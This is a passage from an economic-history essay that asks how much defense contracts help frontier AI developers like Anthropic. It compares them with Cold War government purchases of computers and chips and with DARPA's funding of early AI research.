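A defense contract could be worth more than its price if it persuades other customers to buy. The Pentagon and intelligence agencies have strict security rules, so a bank might think that a model approved for secret data is safe enough for its own. The designation gave companies the opposite signal about Anthropic. Its chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, told the court that financial institutions had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million in total and that one customer had paused a $15 million contract. He said a financial technology company had cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million because of the Pentagon "situation." He also said the partner that switched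 models for the Food and Drug Administration had ended Anthropic's chance at more than $100 million of future revenue.

These examples add up to about $300 million, twice the Pentagon revenue that Ramasamy expected to lose. They were early reactions, and some of the customers may have come back after Judge Lin's injunction. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic still told investors in October that the dispute could lead customers to delay or give up purchases. But companies list almost every risk they can think of in S-1 filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

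There is much less evidence that the Pentagon's approval attracts customers. In February, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a classified-network deal and blacklisted Anthropic. If its approval strongly attracted customers, OpenAI should then have gained on Anthropic, but Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 70% higher than OpenAI's. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The quality and price of the companies' models surely mattered far more than the Pentagon's opinion, so this comparison can rule out only a large effect.

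The signal probably matters most to customers that also work for the government. Unlike a clothing company, an aircraft maker has a good reason to use the same model as the Pentagon. A young developer with no reputation would also gain more from the Pentagon's approval than OpenAI or Google, which are already well known.

### Crowding in

Defense money could also have a larger effect than the formula suggests if it leads companies to do more research of their own. For example, a company might use a government contract to build a laboratory, which could make commercial projects there cheap enough to be worth doing. But defense money could also reduce private research if the government's project takes scarce researchers away from private ones.

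Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tried to measure which effect is larger. They compared government-funded and privately funded research across industries in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, and separately across French companies. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments might fund the industries that are already growing fastest, where private research would rise even without the government money.

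Moretti and colleagues therefore used military spending as a kind of natural experiment. A country's total defense research budget depends heavily on wars and politics, and each industry tends to get a fairly stable share of it. When US defense research rose after the September 11 attacks, aerospace got much more money than the food industry, for reasons that had little to do with either industry's commercial prospects. The economists predicted each industry's funding from the national defense total and the industry's usual share, then checked whether private research rose or fell with it.

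A 10% increase in government-funded research raised private research by roughly 4 to 6%, depending on the version of the paper. Companies also employed more researchers, so the money didn't simply push up wages. In US aerospace, the economists estimated that about $3 billion of defense research funding in 2002 brought in around $1.6 billion of private research, or a little over 50 cents for each public dollar.

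The percentages can't carry over directly to frontier AI, because public money is a tiny part of the total. Applying them mechanically would mean that if CDAO doubled its $2 million obligation to Anthropic, the company should raise its research spending by about half, or billions of dollars, which is absurd. The aerospace ratio is a more sensible guide. At 54 cents per dollar, a $100 million defense contract would bring in another $54 million, and Anthropic's gain would rise from one day to about a day and a half.

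Even this probably overstates how much the money adds. Moretti and colleagues studied government-funded research, while the Pentagon mostly buys access to models that developers have already built. Access fees give a developer little reason to start new research. The prototype agreements did use research funds, but the work they paid for has little in common with designing a new jet engine.

The companies' finances differ too. Public funding is most likely to crowd in private spending when a company has good projects but can't finance them, and Anthropic has more cash than it can quickly turn into computing power. The finding that companies hired more researchers gives the hypothesis some support, but an aerospace company can recruit from a large pool of engineers, while frontier developers compete for a small number of people. They also compete for chips, so a developer that spends more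 may simply take capacity from another.

Crowding in is more plausible at the smaller companies around the frontier developers. A startup that gets $5 million from the Army to build a planning tool may be able to raise another $20 million from investors, and some of that will go to OpenAI or Google for the use of their models. The developer would receive this money as ordinary commercial revenue, so its own defense share wouldn't include it. The amount would have to be very large to make a difference. Even if every defense dollar crowded in private money at the aerospace rate, Anthropic would need about $2.1 billion a year from defense customers to gain a month.

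## Cold War purchases of computers and chips

Defense money affected computers and chips much more than it seems to affect frontier AI. From 1945 to 1960, the US government supplied roughly three-quarters of the money in computing, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In 1962 it bought every integrated circuit, or chip, that American companies sold. Neither product had many civilian customers when the government began ordering, so companies learned to make them largely at the government's expense.

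### The first computers

The Army paid for ENIAC, a computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built to calculate artillery firing tables and finished in 1945. The Navy's codebreakers also needed fast machines, and after the war the Navy worried about losing the engineers who had built them. Two of its reserve officers proposed starting a company to keep the team together. Seventeen companies and several individuals refused to invest, as the economist Kenneth Flamm recounts in *Military Roots*, a chapter of *Creating the Computer* (1988). A financier with Navy connections finally backed the company, Engineering Research Associates (ERA), and the Navy bent its own rules to give it contracts without competition. By one estimate, ERA made 80% of the computers sold in the United States through 1952, measured by value. It was much less successful with civilian customers, and built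 only one copy of its first commercial model.

IBM made its money at the time from machines that sorted and counted punched cards, and its managers saw no commercial market for computers. After the Korean War began in 1950, IBM executives asked the Pentagon and its contractors what they needed, and came back convinced that the government would take about 20 large computers. Many of their colleagues thought the idea foolish, and the company's director of engineering later testified that going ahead had required "guts." His testimony appears in *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971* (1980), a history that IBM's side prepared for the government's antitrust case against the company. IBM developed the machine, the 701, with its own money and built 19 by 1954. The 701 rented for $20,000 a month, compared with about $300 for IBM's other machines.

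Even a fairly small expected government order sometimes affected a company's plans. IBM forecast sales of 250 for the 650, a smaller computer aimed at businesses, including 50 to the government. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, reports that the expected government sales influenced IBM's decision to produce it. IBM eventually sold 1,800. About 80 organizations built computers in the United States during the 1950s, and the military or a defense contractor paid for most of these organizations' first machines.

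### Whirlwind and SAGE

Whirlwind began in 1944 as a flight simulator for the Navy. Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer in charge, soon decided to build a general-purpose digital computer fast enough to keep up with events as they happened. The original budget was $875,000. For fiscal year 1949 alone, MIT asked for almost $1.5 million, about 80% of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics budget. The office was also helping to fund a computer at Princeton, which was expected to cost about $650,000 in total. In 1950 a review panel concluded that Whirlwind had no suitable mission.

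After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the Air Force wanted a way to track incoming bombers, and in 1951 it took over most of the funding for the Whirlwind computer. Altogether the Navy spent about $3.6 million on Whirlwind and the Air Force $13.8 million.

The Air Force then based SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, on the design. Radars sent data over telephone lines to more than 20 centers across North America. At each center a computer combined the data into a single picture of the sky, and operators pointed a light gun at a screen to select an aircraft. A second computer stood by to take over within seconds if the first failed. The Air Force opened the first center in 1958 and finished the network in 1963, at a total cost of $8 billion to $12 billion. By then the main Soviet threat had shifted from bombers to missiles, so SAGE was out of date, though parts of it ran until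 1984.

IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and, according to the National Research Council, earned more than $500 million, or about $9 million per machine. IBM's history of the project puts the cost at $30 million per machine, or almost $1.7 billion in total. The higher figure may include buildings and equipment from other contractors.

SAGE brought in 80% of IBM's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, according to IBM. *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971* cites IBM's sworn answers to the court that SAGE and a smaller program for the B-52 bomber supplied more than half of its US computer revenue in the 1950s. These are shares of the computer business only. IBM's total US revenue in 1949, nearly all from older products, was about $180 million. If the $500 million came in over ten years, it averaged $50 million a year, or just over a quarter of the 1949 total. The share would have fallen as the company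 grew.

### From air defense to commercial machines

Whirlwind's most valuable technique was magnetic core memory. Earlier computers stored data in glass tubes that often failed or as sound pulses that took a long time to read. Forrester's group used tiny magnetic rings, each holding one binary digit in the direction of its magnetization. The computer could read any ring without waiting for others to pass. MIT had replaced all of Whirlwind's memory with cores by 1953. Within five years cores had displaced every other type of computer memory, and they remained dominant until 1973. MIT licensed the technology widely and collected $25 million in royalties on nongovernment sales, more than the Navy and Air Force together had spent on Whirlwind.

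SAGE needed millions of nearly identical cores, more than a laboratory could string by hand. IBM developed machines that partly automated the stringing and testing, and then used core memory in two commercial computers it announced in 1954. One of them, the 704, was two to three times as fast as the 701. A computer scientist who testified in the antitrust case said that aircraft makers, oil companies and chemical firms all took up computing with the 704 at about the same time.

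Real-time operation took longer to reach civilian customers. An airline selling seats has much the same problem as an air defense center, because reports arrive from many cities at once and every clerk needs an up-to-date answer. IBM used its experience from SAGE to build the SABRE reservation system for American Airlines. Later commercial systems also adopted the standby computer.

SAGE also trained people. The RAND Corporation, a research group that worked for the Air Force, set up a nonprofit called the Systems Development Corporation to write the software. By 1963 the nonprofit had trained more than 10,000 people, and 6,000 of them had left for other employers. It chose not to match higher salary offers, partly because it saw itself as a university for programmers.

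In a 1954 analysis, two IBM managers predicted that the SAGE contract would improve the company's commercial computers, give it an advantage over competitors, and reduce what it had to spend on its own research. The last prediction illustrates how defense money can replace private research even when it helps a company. The managers also warned that IBM could end up in "a relatively secondary position" if a competitor had the contract.

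### Chips for missiles and the Moon

Two government programs dominated the early market for chips. The Air Force put them in the guidance computer of the Minuteman II nuclear missile, and MIT used them in the computer it designed for NASA's Apollo spacecraft. Both computers had to be small, light and very reliable, and the buyers cared much less about price than a radio maker would have. *An Existential Entrepreneur*, a paper on the US military and microelectronics, describes the military as a "price-insensitive customer."

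The sales and government shares in the table come from History of Computer Communications.

| Year | Total chip sales | Government share | Assumed average price | Chips sold so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $31 | 0.1 million |
| 1963 | $16 million | 94% | $20 | 0.9 million |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $13 | 4 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | $8.50 | 13 million |
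| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.50 | 40 million |
| 1967 | $228 million | 43% | $3.60 | 103 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.35 | 236 million |

The table's prices are estimates based on Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965), which gave an average price of $20 for 1963 and projected $1 for 1970. The estimates assume that the price fell by the same percentage every year. The number of chips is sales divided by price.

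The government shares are uncertain too. Mowery gives 55% for 1965, based on the same total sales. His figures continue to decline, to 36% in 1969 and 10% in 1978. "Government" also includes NASA, whose Apollo program was part of the Cold War but not of defense spending, and other civilian agencies, so the military's own share was lower than the table suggests.

### How volume lowered the price

A chip factory gets cheaper to run per chip as its engineers gain experience. In the early years many chips on each slice of silicon didn't work. If half of them fail, every good chip has to carry the cost of two, so finding the cause of a defect can lower the cost a great deal. For early semiconductors, the cost of production fell by 20 to 30% each time the total number ever made doubled, according to a 1971 study by the economist John Tilton that Mowery cites. This relationship is called a learning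 curve:

price after n doublings = starting price × (1 − r)^n

Here r is the fall in cost per doubling, with prices used in place of costs. By the estimates in the table, the industry had sold 0.9 million chips by the end of 1963 and 236 million by the end of 1968, about 250 times as many, or eight doublings. Starting from $20, eight doublings at 20% give a price of $3.36, and eight at 30% give $1.15. The assumed 1968 price of $2.35 implies a drop of about 23% per doubling.

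This is only a rough check, since the number of chips depends on the assumed prices. The prices NASA reportedly paid for Apollo's chips fell by a similar amount, from $1,000 each in the first order to $15 in 1963 and $1.58 in 1969, according to a passage posted in the forum thread *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*. That's a weak source, but the fall from $15 to $1.58 would take about eight doublings if prices fell 25% with each one.

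The same numbers allow a rough estimate of how much government orders sped up the fall in chip prices. By the end of 1965, civilian customers had bought only about 3 million of the 13 million chips sold. Without the government's 10 million, the industry's cumulative output would have been about two doublings behind. If the price fell 25% with each doubling, a chip would have cost about 80% more. Civilian customers bought nearly 13 million chips in 1966, so they would have bought the missing 10 million in about ten months, or eight months using Mowery's share for 1965.

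The military's orders probably saved more time than this calculation suggests. Many of the civilian buyers of 1966 wanted chips only because they had become cheap, and some would have waited if the price had been nearly twice as high. But the military probably paid more than average for each chip because it wanted extra testing. If so, it bought fewer chips than the calculation assumes, and its orders saved less time.

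The military also helped spread knowledge of chipmaking. It didn't want a missile to depend on a single factory, so it required each supplier to arrange a "second source," another American company able to make an identical chip. The two companies had to share designs and production methods. The US military also gave large orders to newcomers such as Texas Instruments, while European defense ministries mostly bought from established suppliers.

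### The first supercomputers

The nuclear weapons laboratories and the NSA wanted the fastest computers anyone could build, and they were willing to pay for speed that few businesses needed. Weapons designers simulated an explosion by dividing it into many tiny steps, and a faster machine could handle more steps, which made the result more accurate.

IBM went ahead with the 701 computer partly because it had assurances that the laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore would each take at least one. In 1955 Livermore ordered the LARC computer from Remington Rand, IBM's main rival. The laboratory required every bidder to use transistors, a newer technology, instead of vacuum tubes. The following year IBM started work on Stretch, a supercomputer for Los Alamos, and delivered it in 1961. IBM built seven more, and half of the Stretch machines it sold went to nuclear weapons work. The NSA paid IBM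 to develop faster core memories and supercomputer designs, and in the late 1950s the agency funded a $25 million electronics research program.

IBM lost money on Stretch. But according to History of Computer Communications, the project gave the company better transistors, a way of mounting them in standard modules, and the eight-bit byte. Almost every computer since has used eight-bit bytes.

Government agencies remained important buyers of the fastest computers long after businesses dominated the rest of the market. By 1966, federal agencies had no more than 10% of the computers installed in the United States. But in 1972 they still bought more than 40% of computers in the highest performance class, according to figures Mowery cites from Flamm's *Targeting the Computer* (1987). By 1980 this share had fallen to about 13%. The nuclear weapons laboratories could influence designs even when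 they paid nothing toward development. The Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s received no development money from the nuclear weapons agency, but its makers could expect the laboratories to buy it.

### Limits of the military's role

Private companies paid for some of the most important inventions. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for a better way to amplify and switch calls. In the 1950s the Pentagon paid for about a quarter of Bell's transistor research. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented the integrated circuit in 1958 with little military support.

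Texas Instruments did have the military market in mind, though. Mowery compares the prospect of large orders to a prize, because it led the company to spend its own money on a product that met military requirements. Defense purchases from new companies seem to have shaped the industry at least as much as research funding did. In 1959 new companies received only 22% of federal research contracts in semiconductors but made 63% of the industry's sales.

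Military work also took effort away from other products. IBM's managers worried in 1953 that SAGE would pull away key engineers who had barely finished designing the 650, 701 and 702. The company also had to build a new factory, and could have lost heavily on it if the Air Force had canceled the order. The investment paid off because airlines and manufacturers turned out to want many of the same things as the Air Force.

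By the 1970s, military chips often lagged behind commercial ones, partly because weapons took so long to develop. In 1980 the Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit program to close the gap. The program was supposed to last six years and cost slightly more than $200 million, but it took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. It also used up almost all the money the Pentagon had for research on silicon chips, according to the Defense Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992). By then the military was too small a customer to change the industry's direction.

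Around 1960 the Pentagon required the general-purpose computers it bought to support COBOL, a programming language for business. Manufacturers complied because the Pentagon was such a large customer, and COBOL spread through ordinary companies. In the 1980s the Pentagon wanted contractors to write all defense software in another language, Ada. It hoped commercial programmers would adopt Ada too, but few did.

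The National Research Council also stresses how much private money it took to turn military technology into products. Defense orders could give a company experience and income, but they didn't prepare it to sell computers to businesses. IBM already had factories, salespeople and thousands of business customers from its punched-card machines. ERA had excellent engineers and generous Navy contracts but little contact with commercial users, and it was sold to Remington Rand in 1952.

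These objections do little to weaken the case for early purchases. The government could make chips cheap sooner without having invented them, and if early orders lowered the price, one would expect commercial demand to grow rapidly, as it did. But the military's influence clearly depended on being a large customer, and it was a large customer for chips for less than a decade.

### Defense as a customer then and now

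| | Computers and chips | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demand | Over half of IBM's US computer revenue in the 1950s; all chips in 1962 | Around 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue |
| Timing | Mostly before a civilian market | After a large civilian market |
| Capacity that others could use | Production lines, shared designs, trained programmers | Little that is publicly known |

Defense agencies would have to provide half of Anthropic's revenue to match SAGE's share of IBM's computer business. At Anthropic's early 2026 revenue rate, that would be more than $16 billion a year, over 100 times what the company told the court it expected from Pentagon contracts. A contract worth $100 million a year would move Anthropic ahead by about one day, compared with the at least several months that government orders gained the chip industry.

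The timing differs just as much. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil three years later, after businesses and consumers had paid for most of the early learning. The NSA's reported use of Mythos before its public release is closer to how the weapons laboratories bought supercomputers, but Anthropic had already built the model, and there is no sign that the company needed an NSA order to justify the cost.

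In the early Cold War, the military paid for production capacity as well as finished products. By 1953 the Pentagon was paying for trial transistor production lines at five companies, including AT&T and General Electric, and it helped pay for a large transistor factory in Pennsylvania. The companies could apply what they learned there to civilian products. None of the known agreements with frontier AI developers pays for a data center that the developer can later use to train general models or serve other customers.

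A chip company could also study defects in the parts it made for missiles and use what it learned to improve the chips it sold to all its customers. A frontier developer probably learns much less from military use, since it usually can't see what people ask its model on a classified network.

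## Cold War research funding and the early field of AI

Defense agencies paid for computing research long before it led to products. The most important funder was the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which became DARPA in 1972. ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) in 1962. Within two years, the office was spending more on computer science research than all other federal agencies combined, according to the National Research Council. It also paid for most American research on AI.

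### AI before ARPA

The field began largely with private support. In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop on machine intelligence. He applied with Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and the foundation gave them $7,500. IBM researchers did some of the earliest work in the field, but an internal company report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

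Military agencies also supported some early work on a small scale. The Air Force paid for most of the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and a colleague that proved theorems in logic. Many people regard it as the first successful AI program. At MIT, a military-funded laboratory gave McCarthy and Minsky a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine in 1957. In return, they supervised some of the laboratory's graduate students.

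### How IPTO spent its money

IPTO's first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, wanted people to work with computers directly, at a time when most users handed in punched cards and waited for a printout. The office's budget grew from $9 million in 1962 to $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970.

A program manager with a good idea had to convince only two people, the director of IPTO and the director of ARPA. The office didn't send proposals out for peer review, and it often decided on them within weeks. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how IPTO set up eight "centers of excellence" at universities and gave at least three of them contracts that it renewed every three years. Most of the money went to a few places, including MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. With multiyear contracts, doctoral students could count on support until they graduated.

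The office asked for little in return. Newell, who had moved to Carnegie, recalled telling ARPA only in general terms what his group planned. Once the money arrived, he said, "we did what we thought was right with it."

IPTO's managers were also close to the people they funded. Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal for Project MAC, IPTO's largest early project at MIT, and then apparently reviewed it without outside advice. A few years after leaving ARPA, he returned to MIT and ran the project. Roland and Shiman found few complaints about such arrangements, even from researchers outside the circle. Perhaps the field had so few experts that it was hard to find a reviewer with no connection to the applicants.

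Federal agencies paid for about 70% of university research in computer science from the mid-1970s to 1995. The Pentagon paid for at most about 42% of the total, because the National Science Foundation (NSF) supplied around 40% of the federal money. The Pentagon's share of federal funding was larger in AI, where its research agency, DARPA, provided 73% in 1984. DARPA's share was probably at least as high in the 1960s, when the NSF spent most of its computing money on computers for other sciences.

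### Time-sharing and the AI laboratories

Project MAC received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. Its main purpose was to develop time-sharing, in which one computer switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have it alone. The economics of large computers made this attractive. By a rule of thumb called Grosch's law, a machine's power rose with the square of its price:

power = k × price²

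Here k is a constant. Suppose ten laboratories each have $200,000 for a computer. If each buys its own, each gets one unit of power. If they pool their money and buy one $2 million machine, they get 100 units, or ten per laboratory even when all of them use it at once.

MIT already had a working time-sharing system, designed under an NSF grant, when ARPA began funding Project MAC there. The project started out using that system, which had 24 terminals around the campus by 1964. ARPA then funded a much more ambitious successor, Multics, which eventually supported 1,000 terminals, with up to 300 in use at a time. IBM refused to modify its machines for Multics, so MIT turned to General Electric. Bell Laboratories, another partner, lost patience and withdrew in 1969, and some of its researchers then wrote a simpler system called Unix. Twenty companies were already competing by 1967 to sell time-sharing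 to businesses, in a market worth $20 million a year.

About a third of Project MAC's annual budget went to AI, with few specific objectives. After McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963, IPTO made his new laboratory its third major AI center. In 1965, IPTO gave Stanford enough money for better computers and five large team projects. A fourth center opened in 1966 at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where researchers built a mobile robot called Shakey. Shakey required basic research on how a machine can see its surroundings and plan a series of actions.

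Licklider justified this spending by saying that AI was essential to better military command systems. But the National Research Council reports that researchers felt almost no pressure to produce applications for the first ten to fifteen years. Newell later wrote that nothing like ARPA's support "had been in our wildest imaginings."

### The ARPANET and the funder's influence

IPTO's directors left the details to researchers but had strong views about which subjects mattered. Licklider promoted interactive computing, and his successor, Ivan Sutherland, promoted computer graphics. The next two directors, Robert Taylor and Lawrence Roberts, wanted to connect computers into a network.

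The ARPANET is the best example of the funder overruling the researchers. Roberts wanted ARPA's contractors to share their computers over a network, so that the agency wouldn't have to buy a large machine for every site. When he presented the plan at a meeting, the contractors were unenthusiastic because they feared that outsiders would take up their time and limited computing power. One of them suggested putting a small separate computer at each site to handle the network traffic. This solved part of the problem, and Roberts went ahead.

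The network broke each message into small packets, sent them by whatever routes were free, and reassembled them at the other end. ARPA's contractors connected the first four sites in 1969 and had fifteen of the agency's sites online by 1971. Roberts had planned the network for sharing computers, but email became its most popular use.

Ships, aircraft and moving army units couldn't plug into a telephone line, so ARPA paid for research on sending packets by radio and satellite. These networks worked differently from the ARPANET. To connect them, Robert Kahn, by then at ARPA, and Vinton Cerf designed the common rules that the internet still uses. The military adopted them as a standard in 1980.

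Judging by this record, a funder can sometimes steer research and add to its resources at the same time. The contractors would probably have spent the network money on more computers for themselves, but Roberts made them join a network they didn't want, and nearly everyone benefited.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed a defense bill with an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that limited what research the military could fund. Roland and Shiman say the amendment banned the Pentagon from funding any basic research. The wording quoted by the National Research Council sets a narrower limit, requiring funded research to have a relationship to "a specific military function." A study of machine vision could still qualify for funding if someone explained how it would help a reconnaissance aircraft.

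Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply. Roberts recalled that his office had to produce far more paperwork and take on more development projects, because these made the rest of its budget easier to defend. In reports to Congress, his staff emphasized what AI might do for the military and played down the theory.

The NSF's computing office more than doubled its spending on basic research, from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973, but this made up for only part of the Pentagon's cuts. By 1975 the Pentagon's funding for mathematics and computer science had reached a 20-year low.

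### Heilmeier and the 1970s cuts

George Heilmeier, an engineer formerly at the electronics company RCA, became DARPA's director in 1975. He thought the agency had turned into a second National Science Foundation. Before approving a project, he wanted to know what was new about it, how to measure its success, and what tests it would have to pass midway. Some AI researchers told him that his job was to give money to good people without asking questions. He compared this to asking for "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon."

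These questions are reasonable when public money is involved, but they suit some research better than others. An engineer building a faster radio can promise a certain speed by a certain date, but in 1975 nobody could say when a computer would understand a children's story.

According to Roland and Shiman, IPTO spent about 60% of its money on basic research at the start of the 1970s and about 40% under Heilmeier. The National Research Council dates the change earlier, saying applied work already took more than half of the budget in the early 1970s. The office's total budget barely grew during Heilmeier's two years, while prices rose quickly.

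The damage was uneven. MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon kept most of their AI money, though they had to write more reports and show more results. Robotics did worse. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a skeptical survey of AI that singled out robotics for harsh criticism. A panel the Pentagon set up raised some of the same doubts, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. SRI, which had committed heavily to robots, suffered most.

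### The speech understanding program

In 1971 Roberts started a program to build computers that could follow continuous speech, although a National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and hoped to continue for five more.

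The contractors demonstrated their systems in 1976. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it, but nobody had settled in advance exactly how to run the test. Some DARPA managers concluded that the program had failed, and the agency canceled the program's second five years. Licklider later said that the project had met its main objectives and that this "wasn't enough to save it."

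James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, worked on one of the program's less conventional ideas, which was also the one that lasted longest. They ignored grammar and meaning and relied on statistics about which words tend to follow one another. For example, if a sound could be either "two" or "too," the neighboring words usually show which is right. The Bakers took this approach to IBM and later founded Dragon Systems, which released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words in 1997.

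This came 21 years after DARPA's cancellation, and private companies paid for much of the work. But DARPA had resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984, and from 1986 some of its contracts went to Dragon. The agency withdrew from a sound line of research because a few systems did poorly on a badly planned test, and returned less than a decade later. A field with several large funders would have been less vulnerable to a single decision like that.

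### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA's largest AI program of the Cold War began in 1983. Roland and Shiman estimate that it cost an extra $1 billion over ten years, though DARPA first told Congress it would cost $600 million. DARPA commissioned their book but withdrew its support before they finished, and they never got full access to the agency's records.

Kahn, who now ran IPTO, designed the program. He wanted to restore the research budgets that had shrunk in the 1970s, and Roland and Shiman say he conceived it as "a source of patronage for his professional family." DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sold it to Congress by linking it to President Reagan's military buildup and to fears about Japan, which had started a large AI program.

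#### The planned chain

Kahn drew the program as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would make faster computers possible. The computers would run AI software that could see, understand speech and reason, and the software would go into three military applications at the top:

- The Army would get the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which was supposed to drive itself across hostile terrain using visual sensors.
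- The Air Force would get the Pilot's Associate, which was supposed to respond to a fighter pilot's spoken commands.
- The Navy would get a battle management system, made up of programs that advised commanders during combat at sea.

The applications were supposed to interest the military services in AI and to give researchers concrete goals. The planners wanted machines that could run AI programs about a thousand times faster, at around ten billion instructions per second.

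The plan was weak because each level depended on the ones below it. The Pilot's Associate required reliable speech recognition, which required a very fast computer small enough for a cockpit, which required new chips. If each of four levels had a 70% chance of being ready on time, and the chances were independent, all four would be ready only 24% of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). DARPA's schedule also depended on scientific discoveries that had not yet been made. The Apollo program was enormous too, but its engineers mostly worked from established science.

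#### Where the money went

| Federal AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research, all agencies | $44 million | $86 million |
| DARPA's share of basic research | 49% | 42% |
| Applied research, all agencies | $62 million | $188 million |
| DARPA's share of applied research | 91% | 80% |
| DARPA's share of the total | 73% | 68% |

According to the National Research Council's tables, Strategic Computing accounted for $435 million of federal AI funding from 1984 to 1988, all of it classed as applied research. Funding for basic research also grew, so the program didn't simply replace it.

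Companies got a much larger share of the money than in the 1960s. The National Research Council puts that share at nearly half in one chapter and about 60% in another. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defense companies.

#### What the program delivered

The three applications struggled to meet their milestones, sometimes because the AI wasn't good enough and sometimes because engineers couldn't make it work with the rest of the system. The programs meant to give expert advice relied on rules that engineers had written after talking to human experts. They could do well on a narrow subject, but small changes in practice made them useless. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions that one thing missing was a massive amount of "common sense" knowledge.

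Roland and Shiman conclude that the program never achieved the machine intelligence it promised, but credit it with "some remarkable technological successes." Most of these were in the lower levels of the pyramid. The program supported new computers that used many processors at once, such as the Connection Machine, although many such designs sold badly. It also supported MOSIS, an existing DARPA service through which a student could submit a chip design over the ARPANET and get a working chip back within four to ten weeks. Researchers ran 258 projects through MOSIS in 1981 and 1,880 in 1989.

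DARPA's second round of funding for speech research went better than the first. DARPA and the researchers agreed beforehand on how to measure progress and tested everyone's systems each year on the same material. Successful methods spread quickly, including to companies and foreign universities without DARPA funding. Critics thought the tests also encouraged researchers to try similar approaches.

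DARPA's supporters often cite DART, an AI planning tool that the military used to move troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. A former DARPA director reportedly said that DART alone had justified the agency's entire investment in AI. But the director had a reputation to defend, and the National Research Council gives no calculation to support the claim.

#### Why it ended

By the early 1990s DARPA had shifted its attention from machine intelligence to "high performance computing," with goals such as better weather models. It kept the parts of Strategic Computing that worked, especially the parallel computers, and dropped the weaker ones. Congress made high performance computing a multi-agency program in 1991, and Strategic Computing had ended by 1993.

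*ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of the same history, argues that many of the program's goals were premature. That seems right, since people later achieved several of them with far more computing power and different methods. Bowen's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* contrasts the program's huge spending on AI with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no money, and wonders what would have happened if DARPA had funded networking research instead. But DARPA had already funded networking research, and the web runs on the protocols that Kahn and Cerf designed.

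### Whether defense money created AI or narrowed it

Private sponsors started AI research, but there is a strong case that defense money made it a field. IBM was losing interest in AI just before IPTO opened, and no other American funder was ready to support whole laboratories for a decade. American universities awarded 19 doctorates in computer science in 1966 and more than 900 in 1995, and DARPA's centers trained many of the professors who made that growth possible.

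AI was one of many research fields that depended on military funding. Military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development money in the 1950s, and a disproportionate amount went to MIT and Stanford, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. Because AI was a young field that needed very expensive machines, it had few other sources of funding.

Critics reply that the money went to too few places. As Roland and Shiman summarize the argument, a handful of laboratories, each with its own habits and favorite problems, set the direction for the whole country, while researchers elsewhere had worse equipment and less chance of being heard. IPTO also trained more people than its centers could employ and did little to help them continue the same research at other universities. Many took what they had learned into civilian work, which helped the economy but did less to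 help a rival school of AI develop.

The history of speech recognition only partly supports these critics. The best method came from statistics, outside the mainstream of AI, but the Bakers developed it at one of DARPA's favored centers while working on one of its programs. Light supervision seems to have left room for unusual ideas even when DARPA concentrated its funding.

The evidence of fragility is more convincing. Strategic Computing attracted private investors, who backed startups selling expert systems and computers built to run LISP, then the main AI programming language. These machines were very expensive, and the market for them depended heavily on Strategic Computing. That market collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations arrived, especially from Sun Microsystems.

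Sun was also a product of DARPA's funding. The agency had paid for the Stanford research that led to the first Sun workstation, and it gave universities money to buy workstations. These purchases made up 80% of Sun's sales in its first year. Sun later found plenty of commercial customers. Defense money had also helped the makers of LISP machines get started, but they never found enough commercial customers at the prices they charged.

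### Defense as a research patron then and now

DARPA's share of federal AI research funding fell from 68% in 1988 to just under 9% in the White House's proposal for 2026. The categories have changed, and the newer total includes a lot of medical research, but the drop is too large for definitions alone to explain. DARPA's AI spending has probably also fallen after inflation. It spent $187 million in 1988, or about $500 million in 2025 prices, and an estimated $324 million in 2025.

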